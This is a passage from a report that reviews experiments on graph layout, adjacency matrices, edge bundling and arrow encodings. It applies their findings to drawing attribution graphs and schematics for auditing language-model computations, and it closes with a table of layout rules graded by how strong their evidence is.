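Ware and colleagues (2002) studied which edge crossings make a diagram harder to read. Huang (2008), in *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout*, reports that they gave people shortest-path questions on computer-generated diagrams. Performance depended on how many edges crossed the shortest path itself, rather than on the total number of crossings in the drawing. People also did better when the path had good continuity, meaning it kept roughly the same direction at each node. An investigator who knows which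 route a claim is about can therefore clear crossings from that route first and worry less about crossings elsewhere.

There is some evidence that crossings slow readers down even when they don't involve the lines the reader needs. Körner and Albert found this with diagrams of ranked items. Huang suggests that their result differs from Ware's because the tasks were different. Ware's readers only had to trace a path, while Körner and Albert's had to find the items and reason about their order. An auditor does both, so Körner and Albert's result may be the better guide.

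Kobourov, Pupyrev and Saket (2014), in *Are Crossings Important for Drawing Large Graphs?*, tested bigger diagrams. Sixteen students each answered 64 multiple-choice questions about graphs with 40 or 120 nodes and either 1.5 or 2.5 edges per node. The researchers ran a layout algorithm 10,000 times on each graph, then kept the drawing with the fewest crossings and one with about twice as many. In the small graphs, the extra crossings lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%. In the large graphs, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

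Crossings may matter less in large graphs, as Kobourov and colleagues conclude, but their evidence is thin. An experiment with 16 people can't establish that a drop of 3.2 points is really smaller than a drop of 4.7. Accuracy also fell significantly in the large graphs with 2.5 edges per node, from 83.5% to 77.3%.

The average for large graphs also combines tasks on which crossings had opposite effects. With more crossings, people got significantly worse at finding shortest paths but better at finding the neighbours that two nodes share. The researchers suggest that people may have paid more attention when the drawing looked difficult. An auditor who wants to follow a path should rely on the shortest-path result and assume that crossings still make the task harder.

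### Crossing angles and direct-looking routes

Accuracy and time don't show what goes wrong when someone misreads a diagram, so Huang (2011) recorded where people looked. The first experiment in *Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior* tested 13 postgraduates on social networks of 9 to 11 nodes. Each network was drawn once with crossings on the shortest path and once without. Only one of the five drawings with crossings took people significantly longer than its partner, and their eyes seemed to pass straight over the crossings. Edges that headed towards the target node but led somewhere else did slow people down.

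The crossings in those drawings were nearly at right angles. For the 2008 study, Huang drew a graph of 32 nodes and 43 edges in three ways, keeping one path in place and varying whether and at what angle other edges crossed it. Sixteen people found the path in a median of 6.8 seconds with no crossings, 14.7 seconds with crossings near 90 degrees, and 29.4 seconds with crossings at small angles. At the small-angle crossings, the participants' eyes moved back and forth as if they were unsure which line to follow. Everyone answered correctly, but there was only one path to find.

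The drawing with small angles also had more crossings, so the angle may not explain the whole difference. Huang, Eades and Hong (2014) separated the two effects in *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read*. Twenty-two people judged the length of a path that a set of parallel lines crossed at different angles, and they did better when the angles were larger. In a second experiment, 37 people looked for shortest paths in drawings of real networks. The smallest crossing angle on the path itself predicted their performance best out of four ways to summarise the angles in a drawing, so one very shallow crossing on the path can matter more than the average angle.

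A likely explanation is that neurons in the visual system each respond to a fairly broad range of line orientations. Two lines that cross at a shallow angle have nearly the same orientation, so the eye can easily slip from one to the other.

Crossings seem to matter much less when the reader isn't following a line. When Huang asked people to find the node with the most connections, they said crossings didn't influence them. They made more errors in the drawing with small-angle crossings (25%, against none without crossings), but Huang thinks this was because the edges at each node were bunched together and hard to count. Purchase found no effect from the angles at a node, but never asked people how many edges a node had. Spreading out the arrows that feed a box would probably help an auditor count them.

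The 2008 study also tested people's tendency to follow edges that head towards the target, which Huang calls the geometric-path tendency. In one drawing of a 20-node graph, the shortest path had no crossings but ran well away from the straight line between the two nodes. Fifteen of the 16 people searched a more direct-looking path first, and three gave a wrong answer. One of them said, "I often found the shortest route last".

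The tendency doesn't explain all the errors. In another drawing, the shortest path ran close to the straight line and five people still got it wrong. They spent most of their time in a crowded part of the drawing, and some said that long edges were harder to trust.

In the Dallas schematic, this could decide whether a reader notices the shortcut. If the Texas box sits on the straight line between "Dallas" and "say Austin", and the direct arrow bends around it, someone checking whether any route avoids Texas will probably look at the Texas route first and may stop there. It would be fairer to draw the two routes on either side of the straight line, at about the same distance from it. Huang's experiments didn't test this arrangement directly, but it takes the investigator very little effort.

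### Stress, and what people prefer

Many layout algorithms place the nodes by minimising a quantity called stress. A drawing has low stress if the distance between any two nodes on the page matches the number of steps between them in the graph. A common formula is

$$\text{stress} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\left(\lVert X_i - X_j \rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2}{d_{ij}^2},$$

where $X_i$ is the position of node $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps on the shortest path between $i$ and $j$. Take a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", with no shortcut. If the three boxes are in a straight line, one unit apart, every distance matches and the stress is 0. If they form a triangle with sides of one unit, "Dallas" and "Austin" are one unit apart but two steps apart, so the stress is (1 − 2)²/2² = 0.25.

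*Stress in Graph Drawings* (Mooney, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can see stress, whether they prefer drawings with less of it, and whether it affects how well they read the drawings. Enlarging a drawing changes the result of the formula above, so the researchers used a version that ignores size. They applied it to drawings of random graphs with 10, 25 or 50 nodes.

People with no training could often pick out the drawing with less stress, though only one of the five people interviewed could explain what stress was. In the preference experiment, 75 people chose between pairs of drawings, and for each graph size the typical person chose the lower-stress drawing over 80% of the time. In the reading experiment, 36 people each answered 27 scored shortest-path questions. Accuracy rose steadily as stress fell, with a correlation of 0.97 across the nine stress levels.

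That correlation comes from nine averages, so it shows that the trend was regular but not how large it was. Drawings with less stress also tended to have fewer crossings and more even edge lengths, and the experiment doesn't show which of the three helped. This may not matter for a practical layout, since an algorithm that reduces stress will often improve the other two.

The correlation was 0.94 for graphs with 10 nodes and 0.80 for graphs with 50. Mooney and colleagues take this to mean that stress matters less in larger graphs, and they expect it to make little difference beyond about 100 nodes. With only nine data points for each graph size, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

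People's preferences agreed with their performance in this case, but they don't always. In *A Comparison of User-Generated and Automatic Graph Layouts*, Dwyer, Lee and colleagues (2009) showed people twelve layouts of a friendship network with 50 nodes and about 75 edges. Other people had made nine by hand, and algorithms had made the other three. Each person picked the layout that looked best for four tasks, then a second one, and did the tasks with both. The researchers analysed results from 188 people.

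Nineteen people made a circular layout their first choice, which put it joint third out of twelve. When asked to find a group of six people who were all friends with one another, only 4% of those using the circular layout succeeded, compared with 97% of those using a force-directed layout, which treats the edges as springs. After the tasks, 11 people still said the circular layout was best.

The same experiment shows that counting only crossings can be misleading. The layout with the fewest crossings had 7, against 13 for the next best, and drew all its edges with right-angled bends. The ten people who used it took an average of 27 seconds to find the group of six, against 8 seconds with the force-directed layout, and nobody named it as their final choice. The sample is small and people picked the layouts they used, so the comparison is imperfect. But the result is consistent with an example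 in Huang (2016), *Structure Based Aesthetics and Support of Cognitive Tasks for Graph Evaluation*, where a drawing has no crossings but is hard to read because the algorithm squeezed the nodes together.

People may also misjudge how many crossings a drawing has. In an informal test that Huang describes in the 2008 study, people thought a drawing with 34 crossings had fewer than another drawing of the same graph with 24.

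For very large graphs, it is easier to find out which drawings people prefer than which they can read well. In *Which picture do you prefer?*, Chimani, Eades and colleagues (2014) asked 79 people to choose between drawings of graphs with up to 8,000 nodes. Participants chose the drawing with fewer crossings 65% of the time and the one with less stress 57% of the time. They didn't have to answer questions about the graphs, so the results are useful for making a large graph look appealing, but not for deciding how to draw one for an auditor.

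### Diagrams of causes and effects

Causal diagrams are closer to attribution graphs because their arrows have a direction and often a strength. In *Understanding Indirect Causal Relationships in Node-Link Graphs*, Bae, Helldin and Riveiro (2017) tested whether it helps to place causes before their effects. They also studied how people identify a root cause, the variable where a chain of causes begins.

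Sequential ordering did not play a crucial role in which variable people named as the root cause. Their choice may have been influenced by how many connections a variable had and how strong or certain those connections were.

Either habit could mislead someone who reads an attribution graph. The number of arrows on a box depends partly on the investigator's choices, because a supernode has the arrows of all its members and a looser edge threshold adds more. An investigator who merges twenty features into one box may make that box look like the cause of the answer. Thick arrows are no more reliable, because the strength of a route depends on all its steps.

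The idea of a root cause also fits attribution graphs badly. Strictly, the only starting points are the prompt tokens, which are rarely interesting as root causes, and the error nodes, which are gaps in the explanation. It is better to ask readers which box between the prompt and the answer matters most, and then check their replies against a calculation.

Grabinger, Hauser and Mottok (2023), in *On the perception of graph layouts*, found more benefit from a consistent direction. They tracked the eye movements of 29 people who memorised a six-node causal diagram drawn in three layouts. The arrows ran downwards in one layout, upwards in another, and in no particular direction in the third. People then named the direct causes of one node from memory and looked for changes in an altered version of the diagram.

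People memorised the downward layout fastest. They did better on both memory tasks with it than with the irregular layout, and they also spotted changes better with the upward layout than with the irregular one. Scores did not differ significantly between the downward and upward layouts. Arrows in attribution graphs usually run upwards, and this experiment gives little reason to reverse them.

These results don't really contradict those of Bae and colleagues. A consistent direction can help people remember a diagram without changing which variable they blame. Auditors usually have the diagram in view, so the memory benefit may matter less to them.

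Grabinger and colleagues' findings about closeness are more worrying for auditors. People's eyes often moved between nearby nodes even when no arrow joined them. People also remembered nearby causes better than distant ones. In the irregular layout, 83% named a node's nearby cause, but only 41% named its more distant one. In the downward layout, the figures were 100% and 72%. Each comparison involved just one pair of causes, so something else about those nodes could have contributed. If the same happens in a schematic, an auditor explaining what feeds the answer could leave out an important cause on the far side of the page.

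### How far this applies to attribution graphs

The large graphs in Kobourov and colleagues' main experiment had at most 2.5 edges per node. A pruned attribution graph with 300 nodes and 30,000 edges has 100 per node, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how well people could read a drawing of all of it. In a pilot study with six people, accuracy fell to 39% on graphs with 150 nodes and 3.5 edges per node, even though the researchers used the layouts with the fewest crossings they could find.

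No arrangement of the nodes can solve this problem. A standard theorem called the crossing lemma gives a minimum for the number of crossings in any drawing of a graph with $n$ nodes and $e$ edges, as long as $e$ is at least $4n$:

$$\text{crossings} \ge \frac{e^3}{64\,n^2}.$$

Any drawing of a graph with 300 nodes and 30,000 edges has at least about 4.7 million edge crossings. Better software might halve the crossings in a bad drawing, but nobody could follow a path through the rest.

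Low stress is no more useful at this density. About two thirds of all possible arrows are present, so about two thirds of the pairs of nodes are one step apart, and most of the others are probably two. Low stress would then require nearly every pair of nodes to be about the same distance apart, which is impossible on a flat page. An algorithm could treat strongly connected nodes as closer than weakly connected ones, but the experiments on stress used unweighted graphs.

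The layout findings become relevant once most of the arrows are hidden or left out. The explorer hides most arrows when the user clicks a node or collects a few nodes to keep. A schematic leaves most of them out, and its ten or fifteen boxes and perhaps twenty arrows are close to the sizes that Purchase and Huang tested. At that size, two or three crossings near a right angle probably do little harm, and an investigator can usually remove crossings at shallow angles by hand.

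The experiments mostly left out some properties of attribution graphs, such as how arrows differ in strength. The usual test treats every line the same. It seems safe to assume that a faint arrow crossing the main route matters less to an auditor than a strong one, and that a layout should clear crossings from the strongest route first, but the experiments don't test this.

### Why the explorer can't simply reorder its nodes

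Software that draws graphs in rows usually removes crossings by changing the order of the nodes within each row. Suppose that a lower row has features A, B and C, from left to right, and an upper row has X, Y and Z. Arrows run from A to Z, from B to Y and from C to X. Two arrows cross if the one that starts further left ends further right. For arrows from $p$ to $q$ and from $p'$ to $q'$, with $x$ as the sideways position, this means that

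$$(x_p - x_{p'})(x_q - x_{q'}) < 0.$$

All three pairs of arrows cross. Swapping neighbours in the upper row removes the crossings one at a time:

| Upper row, left to right | Arrows that cross | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | A–Z and B–Y; A–Z and C–X; B–Y and C–X | 3 |
| X, Z, Y | A–Z and C–X; B–Y and C–X | 2 |
| Z, X, Y | B–Y and C–X | 1 |
| Z, Y, X | None | 0 |

In the explorer, however, a node's column shows which token the feature is active on. Suppose A, B and C are active on tokens 1, 2 and 4 of a prompt, and X, Y and Z on tokens 5, 6 and 8. The upper features are on later tokens because the model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The first swap would put Z in the column for token 6, and a reader would wrongly conclude that Z was active there. Every swap in the table would misplace features in this way, so the three crossings have to stay.

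Moving the nodes up or down doesn't solve the problem either. In Ameisen and colleagues' version of the explorer, height shows the layer, so a feature moved up would seem to belong to a later layer.

When several features share a token and a layer, the software can still put them in any order within that column. If X, Y and Z were all active on token 8 in the same layer, for example, the arrangement in the last row of the table would be allowed. Features that promote the answer often share the final token, because the model produces its prediction there. Crossings between earlier columns are much harder to avoid.

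Fixed positions do show each node's token and layer. Without opening any features, a reader can see from the column that a Texas feature is active on "Dallas", and from the height that it is in an earlier layer than the "say Austin" features. If the software moved nodes freely, each box would need a label with its token and layer.

A reasonable compromise is to leave positions fixed in the pane that shows the whole graph, where nobody can trace paths anyway, and let the software rearrange the nodes the user has chosen to keep in a second pane. Each node in the second pane should show its token as text, and the pane should include a clear note that it uses position differently.

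### What position means in a schematic

A box in a schematic may combine features from several tokens and layers, so it has no single correct column or height, and the investigator can put it wherever the arrows are easiest to follow. In the Dallas schematic, height roughly shows the order of the steps. Horizontal position may loosely follow the order of the prompt or mean nothing, and a reader can't tell which from the picture.

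Someone who has just used the explorer is especially likely to misread the layout. If the "Texas" box sits above the word "capital", they may think that the model recognised Texas when it reached that word. They may also assume that two boxes belong together because they are close. Dwyer and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments grouped nearby items this way whether or not the connections supported it.

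Symmetry could mislead in a similar way. Purchase found that people read symmetrical drawings faster, which is a reason to draw two routes as mirror images. But readers may then assume the routes are equally strong, even when one carries three times as much as the other. An investigator who draws them this way should print each route's strength next to it.

The caption should state which positions have a meaning. For a schematic, it could read:

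> Arrows run upwards, from the prompt to the answer. Horizontal position and the distance between boxes have no meaning. The "Texas" box combines features from two tokens and four layers.

(The numbers are invented.) A sentence explaining a picture of the explorer could say that each column is one token and height shows the layer. The part about height would be wrong for the graphs by Lindsey and colleagues, which use height differently, so the investigator has to check which version produced the picture.

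A caption can't correct the impression a misleading picture gives, and some readers won't read the caption. If an unrelated box sits above an important word, the investigator should move the box and also explain that its position has no meaning.

### Layout rules, graded by evidence

These rules are for schematics and for small sets of nodes in the explorer. The grades reflect how well the experiments support each rule for small diagrams with few lines, and they should be lower for denser ones. When two rules conflict, for example because clearing a route pushes unrelated boxes together, the investigator should usually follow the one with better evidence.

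| Rule | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Keep other arrows from crossing the route that the claim is about. | Purchase and Ware and colleagues found that crossings impair path tracing, and Kobourov and colleagues found the same in graphs of 120 nodes. | Strong |
| If arrows must cross, make them cross at close to a right angle. | Huang, Eades and Hong found this in two experiments, and eye tracking supports it. | Strong |
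| Choose between layouts by testing readers on a question, not by asking which one they like. | Dwyer and colleagues found that a fairly popular layout made one task almost impossible. | Moderate |
| Put boxes that are many steps apart far from each other. | Mooney and colleagues found that accuracy rose as stress fell, but crossings and edge lengths changed too. | Moderate |
| Make all the arrows run in the same general direction. | Grabinger and colleagues found that this helped memory, while Bae and colleagues found that sequence was not crucial. | Mixed |
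| Keep unrelated boxes apart, and important causes near their effects. | Grabinger and colleagues tested this on one diagram with six nodes. | Weak |
| Don't put one route on the direct line and hide its rival off to the side. | Huang observed 16 people, and the tendency did not explain all their errors. | Weak |
| State in the caption what height, sideways position and distance mean. | This follows from the different conventions in use. | Untested |

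## Drawing dense connections, direction, sign and strength

A good layout helps only if a diagram has few enough lines to follow, and for a long time nobody had measured how many lines readers can follow. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 experiments on node-link diagrams. Only 37% used any graph with more than 100 nodes, and only 34% used any with more than 200 edges. Experimenters tended to pick round numbers of nodes, such as 20, 50 and 100, often without giving a reason. Only 33 of the experiments used directed graphs.

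### Where node-link diagrams stop working

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how large and dense a network drawing can get before people can no longer find paths in it. Twenty-two people with a background in computer science looked for the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in 42 drawings. The graphs had 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. People could answer "unsure", but they couldn't highlight or move anything.

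Participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time once a graph reached 100 nodes with two edges per node, 75 nodes with four, or 50 nodes with six. Graphs of these sizes have 200 to 300 edges. With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, about one answer in six was right, no better than guessing.

Response time was a poor guide to difficulty. In the densest graphs, people did not take longer as the number of nodes rose, perhaps because they quickly saw that the task was too hard and chose "unsure". The researchers also measured pupil size and brain activity, which can rise with mental effort. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell. This analysis left out the "unsure" answers, so some people seem to have stopped trying but answered anyway. An auditor could do the same, and no one could tell from the auditor's answer alone.

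Features of the whole drawing, such as its size and total number of crossings, generally affected difficulty more than features of the shortest path did. This result is tentative because the researchers hadn't designed the drawings to test it, but it suggests that removing lines from a crowded diagram may help more than tidying the path the reader needs to trace.

A pruned attribution graph with 30,000 edges has at least 100 times as many as these readers could handle. Heavier pruning may not be enough. Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph has only 55 nodes at the default threshold, but if two thirds of the possible edges remain, as in the larger graph, it still has almost 1,000 edges, or 18 per node.

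A sensible limit for a static picture is about 25 boxes and 50 arrows, the smallest and sparsest combination in the experiment. The explorer can show far more, but only because its users read it as a series of small graphs.

### Adjacency matrices

An adjacency matrix avoids tangled lines by showing the graph as a table, with a row and a column for each node and a mark where two nodes are connected. The one below shows the small "Austin" graph from the pruning example, with an invented weight for each of the two arrows that leave the prompt.

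| From ↓ To → | Texas | Capital feature | Say Austin | Austin (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" (token) | +4 | | | |
| "capital" (token) | | +2 | | |
| Texas | | | +3 | +2 |
| Capital feature | | | +1 | |
| Say Austin | | | | +6 |
| Error node | | | | −2 |

In a matrix, each arrow has its own cell, so arrows can't overlap, and a dense graph takes up no more room than a sparse one. To see what feeds the answer, a reader looks down the last column. Following a path is more work because the reader has to find a new row at every step, going along the "Dallas" row to the "Texas" column, then along the "Texas" row to the "say Austin" column, and so on.

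The best-known comparison of the two forms is a 2004 experiment by Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. Fekete (2014) summarises the results: node-link diagrams were preferable for small, sparse graphs, and matrices were more readable for larger or denser ones on every task except finding a path. The densest graphs had 3,600 edges, or 36 per node, which is well short of the 100 per node in a pruned attribution graph but much closer than most experiments have come.

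Later results have been less favourable to matrices. In *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2018) tested 864 people online with a network of 258 cooking ingredients, with about four edges per node, and another of 332 airports, with about six. Participants could zoom and highlight. Node-link diagrams did better on most questions about connections and paths. Matrices did better on some questions about groups and on finding the neighbours two nodes share, which a reader can do by scanning two rows for columns marked in both.

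The matrices were hard to read partly because a cell could be far from its labels. In one example, people found 79% of the neighbours of a node near the top of the matrix but only 50% for a node at the bottom. On the ingredients network, people judged the length of a path faster with the matrix, but many had given up and guessed, so time was again a misleading measure.

*Me! Me! Me! Me! A study and comparison of ego network representations* (Ehlers, Pahr and colleagues, 2024) tested displays closer to the explorer's view of a single node. The 120 participants saw a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, arranged around one character, with darker lines or cells for stronger links. On four of six tasks, they made significantly more errors with the matrix than with at least one of three node-link designs. For shared neighbours, where Okoe and colleagues had found an advantage for matrices,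 the median error rate was 0.35 with the matrix and 0 with an ordinary node-link diagram. The designs did not differ significantly for finding the strongest link.

These contradictions are typical. Ehlers and colleagues reviewed 21 comparisons and found that node-link diagrams were clearly better for following paths and checking whether two nodes are connected, but results for most other tasks conflicted. Okoe and Jianu, in *Ecological Validity in Quantitative User Studies*, revisited the 2004 experiment and showed that minor changes to a task's wording or to the interaction could change the outcome significantly. The advantage for paths is therefore the only finding here settled enough for an auditor to rely on.

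Matrices may still be useful for getting an overview of a directed graph. *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations* (2022) reports a test of 150 people on five tasks, including judging density, finding clusters, and comparing the number of arrows into and out of a node. Some of the networks had 500 nodes. Matrices were the most reliable form across the tasks, but none of the tasks involved following a path.

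An auditor also needs to read the labels, but on a screen 1,080 pixels high, each row of a 300-node matrix is less than four pixels tall. Grouping the features into 20 or 30 supernodes first would make the rows tall enough to read. The auditor could then put matrices for two prompts side by side, with the same supernodes in the same order, and look for cells that differ. Okoe and colleagues cite an experiment by Alper and colleagues in which matrices worked better than node-link diagrams for comparing weighted graphs.

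### Direct causes and causes with steps in between

Those experiments covered connections in general, while *Visual Causality* (Vo, Lazarova and colleagues, 2020) covered causal ones. In the first of its two studies, matrices were better for understanding direct causes, and node-link diagrams were better for causes that act through intermediate steps.

This is probably the most useful result for auditors, because they ask both about direct causes ("What feeds 'say Austin'?") and about causes with a step in between ("Did the model go through Texas?"). The result also fits how people read the two forms. In a matrix, a direct cause is a single cell, while a cause with two intermediate steps is three cells, each in a different row.

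It is harder to reconcile with Okoe and colleagues' finding that people were less accurate with a matrix when asked whether two nodes were connected, since that question also concerns a single cell. The size of their matrices may explain the difference, because people had to zoom in to read the labels and then scroll between labels and cells. An investigator should therefore rely on a matrix for direct causes only if all the labels are readable at once.

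The second study was about confounders, which are common causes of two other variables, and colliders, which are common effects of two others. Node-link diagrams were more effective for identifying both, particularly when a radial algorithm laid them out by arranging the nodes around a centre.

Both patterns can mislead someone reading an attribution graph. For example, the Texas features might feed both "say Austin" and a feature for state government. The state government feature would then be active whenever the model gets the answer right, and an auditor might think it helped produce the answer, even if no arrow leads from it to the answer. Drawing two arrows that visibly fork from the Texas box makes this mistake less likely.

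At a collider, a reader may give one cause too much credit. If "say Austin" receives 3 from Texas and 1 from "capital" and has a threshold of 3.5, neither input can activate it alone, but the thicker arrow from Texas can make Texas look sufficient. The investigator could print the threshold in the box or write "needs both" where the arrows meet.

In a full attribution graph, nearly every feature is both a common cause and a common effect, so these patterns become useful only after the investigator has grouped the features and hidden the weak arrows. The result for radial layouts is not a strong reason to give up the usual upward arrangement, because Ehlers and colleagues found no notable differences in performance between radial, layered and ordinary node-link diagrams, although they didn't ask about causes.

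### Merging lines into bundles

Another way to deal with too many lines is edge bundling, which bends lines with similar routes until they run together. This makes the drawing look less cluttered and large-scale patterns easier to see.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues note in their 2018 survey that some experiments used graphs with many edges to show the benefits of techniques such as bundling. Such experiments can show that bundling helps with clutter, but they don't establish that people can still tell which nodes are connected.

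Merging arrows into a bundle can suggest connections that don't exist. Suppose a prompt mentions two cities, and the graph has one arrow from "Dallas" to Texas and another from "Oakland" to California. If the software merges the arrows in the middle, the reader sees two lines enter the bundle and two leave it, which could equally mean that "Dallas" connects to California. In general, a fully merged bundle with $m$ sources and $n$ targets is consistent with up to $mn$ connections. If five sources each feed a different one of five targets, the bundle suggests 25 connections, 20 of which don't exist.

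Bundling arrows also hides their sign and strength, because the merged part can show only one width and one colour. A reader can't tell, for example, that a bundle contains one arrow of +3 and another of −2.5.

A bundle implies no false connections if every source in it feeds every target. Such groups are probably common in a graph with two thirds of all possible arrows, but the bundle still hides the individual weights, and a pair of supernodes would show the same thing more clearly. Bundles are best kept out of schematics. The explorer could offer them as an option when showing the whole graph, as long as clicking a node separates its arrows again.

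### Arrowheads and tapered lines

When many arrows enter one node, their heads pile up and hide one another. In *An Extended Evaluation of the Readability of Tapered, Animated, and Textured Directed-Edge Representations*, Holten, Isenberg and colleagues (2011) say this was the main reason arrows did badly in an earlier experiment of theirs. The best alternative was a tapered line, wide at the source and narrow at the target, which clearly beat arrows, curved lines and lines that changed colour or brightness along their length. Adding curvature or a change in brightness to the taper brought no significant improvement.

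In a follow-up, *Performance Evaluation of Tapered, Curved, and Animated Directed-Edge Representations in Node-Link Graphs*, Holten, Isenberg and colleagues (2010) asked people whether a directed link ran from one node to another in graphs of 60, 90 and 135 nodes. People did about equally well with tapered lines and lines with moving dashes, and worse with curved lines. Unlike moving dashes, tapered lines also work in print.

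The advantage over arrowheads seems to depend on how cluttered the diagram is. In *Evaluating Multi-attributes on Cause and Effect Relationship Visualization*, Bae, Ventocilla and colleagues (2017) tested both marks on causal diagrams with only 18 nodes and 25 edges. People got the direction right 95.5% of the time with each mark.

Tapers can also fail when there is too much clutter. Guckes and colleagues report that when von Landesberger and colleagues tried them on a graph of people's movements between places, the lines covered one another. That graph was denser than the ones in Holten's experiments, and its nodes had to stay at their places on the map. The explorer's graph is also dense, and its nodes are also fixed. With an average of 100 arrows leaving each node, the wide ends would pile up at the source instead of the heads piling up at the target.

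An attribution graph hardly needs a mark for direction, because every line in the explorer runs upwards from its source. The explorer can therefore leave out arrowheads and tapers and use line width for something else. A schematic should keep ordinary arrowheads, because many of its readers won't know this convention and grouping can create arrows that run both ways between two boxes. With 50 arrows or fewer, the arrowheads shouldn't cause much clutter.

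### Strength, certainty and sign

Bae and colleagues' experiment is also the most useful on strength and certainty. Sixty-four people recruited online judged both on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted an answer as right if it was within one level of the true value. "Hue" here means a range from cyan for weak causes to blue for strong ones.

| Mark for strength | Mark for certainty | Strength right | Certainty right | Direction, strength and certainty all right |
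|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Brightness | 75.5% | 77.8% | 63.4% |
| Hue | Fuzziness | 74.7% | 76.4% | 55.3% |
| Hue | Dashes | 75.2% | 67.2% | 50.1% |
| Printed number | Printed number | 86.3% | 86.3% | 76.5% |

These figures overstate how well the visual marks worked. The true values were spread evenly over the five levels, so someone who always answered 3 would have been counted as right 60% of the time.

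Bae and colleagues conclude that width works better than hue, but the two were practically equal on strength alone. Width's advantage is in the last column, which also depends on the mark for certainty. Brightness could be responsible for that advantage, since it was always paired with width and never with hue. People did rate the diagrams that used width as easier to understand.

Printed numbers did better than every visual mark, even though people had to convert them to the five-point scale (0.95 became level 5, for example). An auditor who only needs the number would not have to convert it. A schematic with twenty arrows has room for a number on each, so there is little reason to make readers estimate strength from thickness alone.

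None of the marks in this experiment showed a connection's sign. Two clearly different hues, such as blue for promoting and orange for suppressing, are a reasonable choice despite the weak results for hue, because telling blue from orange is much easier than judging a position on a scale from cyan to blue. However, all the participants had passed a test for colour blindness, and some auditors would fail one. A suppressing arrow should therefore also end in a flat bar instead of an arrowhead, as in many diagrams of gene regulation.

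That leaves no good visual mark for certainty. Bae and colleagues left out brightness with hue and fuzziness with width because Guo and colleagues had found that the first pair doesn't work well and the second should be avoided. If hue shows sign and width shows strength, brightness and fuzziness are both ruled out, and dashes did worst in the table. It is also unclear what certainty would mean for an arrow in an attribution graph, because its weight is exact within the local replacement model. An auditor needs to know whether anyone has checked the connection in the original model. A tick beside each arrow that an intervention has confirmed would show this without using colour or width.

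For comparing routes, the score that the pruning algorithm already computes for each edge is a better choice for arrow width than the edge's weight. This score, $\hat{A}_{ts}\,\phi_t$, is the source's share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence on the output. If width represents weight instead, the thickest arrow can lie on the weaker route.

In the small "Austin" graph, the arrows from Texas have weights of 3 to "say Austin" and 2 directly to the answer, so the indirect route looks one and a half times as strong as the direct one. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.20, which make the indirect route more than twice as strong. With arrow widths based on these scores, the total width of the arrows going into any box between the prompt and the answer equals the total width of those coming out, at least before pruning. For Texas, 0.65 comes in from "Dallas", and 0.45 and 0.20 go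 out.

The score ignores signs, so line colour has to show them. The score also depends on which output the investigator traced. These experiments did not test widths of this kind on readers. The caption should state which quantity the width shows, because the two quantities can rank the same arrows differently.

### A form for each question

The table below lists a recommended form for each of the auditor's questions, plus one for comparing prompts. The node-link diagrams should have at most about 25 boxes and 50 arrows.

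| Question | Recommended form | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does a path run from A to B? | Let software find the path, then draw it as a node-link diagram. | Node-link diagrams beat matrices for paths in nearly every comparison. |
| What lies between them? | Draw the strongest routes as a node-link diagram. | Vo and colleagues found this form better for causes with intermediate steps. |
| Which of two paths is stronger? | Draw both routes and print the total that each one carries. | Printed numbers beat visual marks, but nobody tested whole routes. |
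| What feeds this node? | Use a sorted table of inputs, or a matrix to see several nodes at once. | Vo and colleagues found matrices better for direct causes. |
| Is anything unexpected present? | Scan a matrix of supernodes, then open the individual features. | Matrices did well on overview tasks, but these did not include finding anomalies. |
| Does the graph support the sentence? | Use a schematic with signed numbers on the arrows, and a table for each box that matters. | This combines the results above and is untested. |
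| How do two prompts differ? | Put two matrices side by side, with the rows in the same order. | Alper and colleagues found matrices better for comparing weighted graphs. |

A sorted table beats any drawing when the question is about one node with more than about ten inputs. In this invented example, "say Austin" has 100 incoming arrows:

| Input to "say Austin" | Weight | Share of input |
|---|---|---|
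| Texas | +3.0 | 30% |
| Capital | +1.5 | 15% |
| Southern states | −1.0 | 10% |
| Error node | +0.5 | 5% |
| 60 other inputs that promote it | +2.5 | 25% |
| 36 other inputs that suppress it | −1.5 | 15% |

The table lists the strongest input first, so the reader doesn't have to compare line widths or shades. The last two rows show that weak inputs supply 40% of the total, more than Texas does. A drawing would need 96 extra lines to show this, and most investigators would leave them out. The table separates promoting inputs from suppressing ones because a single row for all 96 would show only the net +1.0.

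Bae and colleagues' results for printed numbers support this recommendation indirectly, but none of these experiments compared a sorted table with a drawing. For a node with three or four inputs, arrows labeled with numbers should work just as well. The table also shows only a node's direct inputs, so an auditor who wants to know what feeds Texas has to open another table. After two or three tables, it is easier to draw the path.

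## Whether simpler diagrams lead to more accurate conclusions

A diagram of one path leaves out nearly everything else in the graph. This makes it easier to follow, but may not lead readers to more accurate conclusions. The best evidence comes from psychology experiments in which people used causal diagrams to make everyday decisions, such as how to lose weight. The results favour simple diagrams quite strongly. However, the experimenters already knew which part of the diagram mattered, which an auditor often doesn't know.

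### Diagrams cut to fit the question

In *It's Complicated*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2021) reduced a UK government map of the causes of obesity, which has over 100 nodes, to a smaller diagram. They wrote questions about people who wanted to manage their weight. Each question offered four suggestions, one of which was correct according to the diagram. One group of participants saw the whole diagram with every question, another saw only the two to four nodes that led to the correct answer, and a third saw no diagram.

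People with the cut-down diagrams chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 68% for people with no diagram. People with the full diagram also chose correctly 68% of the time, even though it contained everything they needed.

The researchers also asked about an invented topic, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The topic was an alien dance-off in which some aliens make others dance faster or slower. If Durk slows Urv down, for example, removing Durk speeds Urv up. People got 81% of these questions right with a cut-down diagram and 63% with the full one.

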